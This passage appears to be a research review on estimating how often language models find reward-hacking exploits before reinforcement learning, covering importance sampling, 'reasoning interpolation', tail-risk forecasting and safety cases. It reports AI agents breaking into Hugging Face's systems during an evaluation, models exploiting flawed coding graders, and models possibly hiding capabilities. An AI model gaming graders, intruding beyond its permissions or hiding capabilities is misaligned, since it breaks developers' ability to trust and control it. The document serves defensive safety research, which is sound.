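In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of the agents' cybersecurity skills. The incident alone doesn't show whether reinforcement learning introduced this behaviour or made an existing tendency more frequent. To tell, we would need to know how often the same model does this in the same evaluation before reinforcement learning. If it did so even once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning could have led to the intrusion just by making the existing behaviour more frequent.

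## Whether a developer can show beforehand that an exploit is out of reach

An exploit's starting rate can help explain an incident after a run. Before the run, a developer might also use the rate to argue that the model won't learn the exploit. This argument has three premises: the rate is so low that the expected number of instances in the whole run is far below one, nothing else in training will raise the rate, and the developer hasn't overlooked a more common exploit. If all three hold, the model is very unlikely to learn to cheat.

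This reasoning could form part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation* (2026), from the research group EleutherAI, outlines a version of this argument. It acknowledges that a measurement can badly underestimate the exploit's rate and that the developer may overlook a more common exploit.

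### The cost of showing that a rate is low

By the discovery formula, a run of 76,800 rollouts has less than a 1% chance of sampling an exploit only if the exploit's rate is below about one in 7.6 million. A developer using ordinary sampling would need about 23 million samples with no exploits to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. That is about 300 times as many samples as the run draws, and the ratio is the same for a run of any length.

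A developer could accept a weaker standard, since the exploits in Lyu and colleagues' main runs earned hundreds of rewards before they spread. But that number depends on the learning rate and other settings. The strict standard takes a lot of resources to meet, but it doesn't depend on how fast an exploit grows after its first reward.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing samples from a second model that cheats more often, then correcting for the difference. EleutherAI takes only the opening of the reasoning from the second model and lets the model under study write the rest. With m samples, the estimated exploit rate is

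(1/m) × Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

Here yᵢ is the opening of sample i, and Eᵢ is 1 if the sample ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The model under study would write that opening with probability p(yᵢ), and the second model with probability q(yᵢ).

Suppose a model starts one in a million rollouts with a plan to fool the grader, and half of those plans succeed. A second model starts with the same plan half the time. Out of 100 openings sampled from the second model, about 50 contain the plan, and when the first model continues them, about 25 end in exploits. Each exploit is weighted by the first model's probability of starting with the plan divided by the second model's, which is 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. Adding up the weights and dividing by 100 gives one in 2 million, which is the first model's actual exploit rate. Ordinary sampling would typically need millions of rollouts to find one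 exploit.

EleutherAI tested the method on coding problems with deliberately flawed graders. One grader skipped every test if the program contained a certain phrase, and another left the expected answers in a module that the program could import. Each problem came with a hint about its flaw, so the measured exploit rates are probably higher than they would be without it. A second, secure grader checked whether programs that passed the flawed one worked.

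The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of 14 kinds of exploit and measured how often it used other kinds as training progressed. To get openings for importance sampling, they used a technique they call "reasoning interpolation". They fine-tuned another copy of the model, the "donor", on problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. When the donor was allowed to reason, it still cheated about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually showed an intent to cheat. The researchers gave the first words of this reasoning to the model under study as openings.

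The openings have to be natural for the model under study and likely to lead to cheating. At the first checkpoint, that model gave a typical five-word opening from the donor a probability of about one in 7 million, and the donor's openings led to an exploit 4.1% of the time. It gave a typical opening written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 a probability of about one in 3 trillion, and those openings led to an exploit 0.5% of the time.

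| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 6.6 × 10⁻² |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was too low by a factor of nearly 100,000. On similar prompts, it implies that only about one in 4,300 runs of 76,800 rollouts each would contain an exploit, while the measured rate implies about 22 exploits per run. The measured rate is uncertain because it rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but even the bottom of its 95% range is thousands of times higher than the estimate. The last two estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability but can happen in a weighted average when a few samples have very large weights.

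### Why the estimate was too low

Most of the early exploits followed ordinary reasoning. At checkpoint 15, the researchers found 56 exploits, and in 62.5% of them the reasoning never used a word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". When such a word did appear, it typically came about three quarters of the way through the reasoning. By checkpoint 44, only 17% of exploits lacked such a word. A word search can miss a plan to cheat that uses other words, so the true share of accidental exploits may be somewhat smaller. Still, the donor's openings announced an intention to cheat from the start, and the model's early exploits seldom began that way.

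In the earlier example, suppose the model also finds the exploit through ordinary reasoning once in 10,000 rollouts. If the second model practically never reasons that way, the estimate stays at one in 2 million, which is about 200 times too low. The formula is correct on average as long as the second model could produce every relevant opening, but a realistic number of samples usually misses the openings that matter most.

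The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The researchers tried to predict from the first few checkpoints which kinds of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of attempts. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen exploit type that emerged gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Reasoning interpolation had an AUC of 1.00 (perfect separation), compared with 0.82 when the openings came from a donor in a different model family and 0.52 when Claude wrote them.

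The test was easy. No exploit emerged in 10 of its 16 cases, and 8 of those 10 came from models that hadn't trained on exploits at all. The other two came from the exploit-trained model, and a random ranking of its eight exploit types would put those two last one time in 28.

The models also learned by supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. EleutherAI had earlier found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking with reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning was cheaper and more predictable. But fine-tuning examples can raise an exploit's rate even if the model never samples it. In reinforcement learning, the rate might stay flat until the exploit is first rewarded and then climb quickly, leaving little trend to detect beforehand. The experiment therefore tests a way to measure rare exploits, but it is unclear how well the method would predict a reinforcement learning run.

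### Other ways to estimate rare behaviour

Importance sampling has worked better for harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) obtained their second model by steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, the steered model can generate just the first few tokens and the ordinary model the rest. On 313 harmful requests, 1,000 samples per request gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

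The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it can't show whether the method works for much rarer behaviour. The rate of harmful answers may also be easier to estimate than the rate of exploits. To give a harmful answer, a model mostly has to comply instead of refusing, and steering can push it towards that one choice, whereas many different lines of reasoning can lead to an exploit.

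Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can change the rate by several orders of magnitude. Of 25 rewordings of one request, the one with the largest effect raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers from about one in 8 million to 28%. If exploit rates are as sensitive to wording, a starting rate measured on test prompts may be badly wrong for the training prompts. The experiments covered single-turn requests to models that don't reason before answering, so they don't show how the method would perform on a coding agent.

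Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem whose answers they could check: how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice. The models had one, two or four layers, and the target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true values with about 4.3 billion random inputs but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

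One approach, importance sampling, searched for inputs that trigger the token. The other, activation extrapolation, recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimated how often activations would reach the region that produces the token. Its best version split each activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, assuming the two parts vary independently. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

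EleutherAI's estimates failed because the donor searched in the wrong place. Activation extrapolation is still attractive because it doesn't need to find an example of the behaviour, so it might avoid this problem. However, an exploit is a whole program or a series of actions, which is much harder to model than a single token.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. In a safety argument, that zero would look like the best possible result. They propose a way of scoring estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. They also break a rare event into stages, so that a one-in-a-billion event might become nine successive events that each happen one time in ten. This staged method did best, or nearly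 so, when both kinds of error were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a run is safe should usually prefer an estimate that errs high.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) offer a general framework but describe research on these methods as "still in its infancy". Researchers have also begun to study models whose internals they can't inspect, as in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

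### Forecasting from a smaller sample

An exploit can be rare on average but common on a few prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict the worst cases in a large set of prompts from a small one. They measure the chance that each prompt in the small set produces the behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest values.

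The method assumes that −log p, where p is the chance of the exploit on the worst prompt found so far, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose p is 10⁻⁸ for the worst of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the method forecasts a p of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about one in 2,400 for the worst of 100,000.

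Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these tests measured the probability of a fixed harmful text or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information.

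A developer could use this method to estimate how exploitable the worst prompts in a training set are without testing all of them. However, Jones and colleagues assume that the small and large prompt sets come from the same distribution. They also forecast the behaviour of a fixed model, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model after every batch.

### When the starting model changes

A measured starting rate applies only to the version of the model that developers tested. Developers train in several stages, and a later stage can teach the model a step or a fact it lacked before. If new training data raises an exploit's rate from one in 10 million to one in 10,000, the expected number of exploits in a run of 76,800 rollouts rises from 0.008 to about 8.

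The new data doesn't have to contain examples of cheating. In preliminary experiments reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack but never demonstrated it. These documents could make a model hack either more often or less often. Golechha and colleagues, however, found that documents didn't have much effect on GPT-OSS.

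Distillation can accidentally teach a model exploits. Developers often keep only the teacher's answers that pass a check, which removes failed attempts but leaves successful cheats in the data. This happened in *Countdown-Code*. Measuring the model before distillation would have missed the new risk. A small sample afterwards could have missed it too, because the fine-tuned models still cheated very rarely before reinforcement learning.

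In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them, so the teacher's scores can be flawed like any other reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes one setting in which the teacher strongly favoured pathological answers that the student rarely wrote at first, and training then made them more common.

An earlier round of reinforcement learning can have similar effects. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning amplified behaviour that a model had acquired in earlier stages. For example, one run might teach a model to read test files, and the next run's grader might have a flaw that depends on what those files contain. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, however, one stage left the next with almost nothing to learn from. The order of the stages can therefore make an exploit easier or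 harder to reach.

The rate can also rise within a single run, for example through partial credit, easier prompts or hints that widen exploration. A model with a low sampled rate for a behaviour may still be capable of it and be avoiding it on purpose.

### Exploits missing from the list

Even perfect measurements of how often known exploits occur don't limit how often unknown ones might. Suppose a developer lists 50 exploits and shows that each occurs less than once in 100 million rollouts. Together, they occur less than once in 2 million rollouts. But if the developer has missed an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, a run of 76,800 will almost certainly sample it. Yudelson and Ivanov overlooked an exploit even in their own synthetic environment.

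The more sophisticated methods don't solve this problem, because EleutherAI's donor needs examples of the exploits it is supposed to find, and steering needs examples of the behaviour to steer towards. EleutherAI tested the model on kinds of exploit it hadn't trained on, but all of them were flaws in coding graders with similar formats.

A developer can use ordinary samples to roughly estimate how often a model produces kinds of exploit that haven't been seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of samples. If a developer finds two kinds of exploit, once each, in 10,000 rollouts, the estimate is that unseen kinds make up about two in 10,000 rollouts, the same share as the exploits already found. EleutherAI's results at the first checkpoint were similar, and four other kinds of exploit didn't appear in ordinary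 samples until checkpoint 25 or later.

A stronger check can also catch exploits that nobody listed. EleutherAI's secure graders and the exact answer check in *Countdown-Code* flag any program that passes the training grader without doing the task. In ordinary training, a developer might instead have experts review some of the rewarded rollouts. If they review 1,000 and find no exploits, the exploit rate among rewarded rollouts is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, so a run with 20,000 of them could still contain about 60 exploits. The review would also miss any exploit that the experts don't recognize.

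### Using the measurements to reduce risk

A developer who can't prove that an exploit is out of reach can still use these measurements to compare possible runs. If two starting models have the same graders and training settings, the one that cheats much more often in ordinary samples is riskier. A single importance-sampling estimate is a poor basis for this comparison. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, EleutherAI's estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. When the settings differ too, the developer also needs to know how the exploit spreads during training, which Deng and colleagues' simulator is meant to predict.

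The measurements can also help a developer decide which graders to fix first. Deng and colleagues cite reports that hacks and loopholes have begun to appear faster than developers can filter or repair them, so fixing everything may not be practical. Their simulator can identify the training prompts that contribute most to hacking. If early exploits often come from ordinary reasoning, as EleutherAI's results suggest, developers should test graders with careless programs as well as deliberate attacks, and first repair the flaws that a model could trigger by accident.

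A developer should measure again whenever the earlier figure may no longer apply, such as after a new stage of training or a change to the prompts or grader. During a run, the training rollouts provide ordinary samples without extra sampling. If a known exploit doesn't appear in 100 steps of 256 rollouts each, the developer can be 95% confident that its average rate over those steps was below about one in 8,500. Importance sampling estimates that keep rising over several checkpoints could give an earlier warning, so that the developer could pause to inspect the grader before the exploit becomes common.
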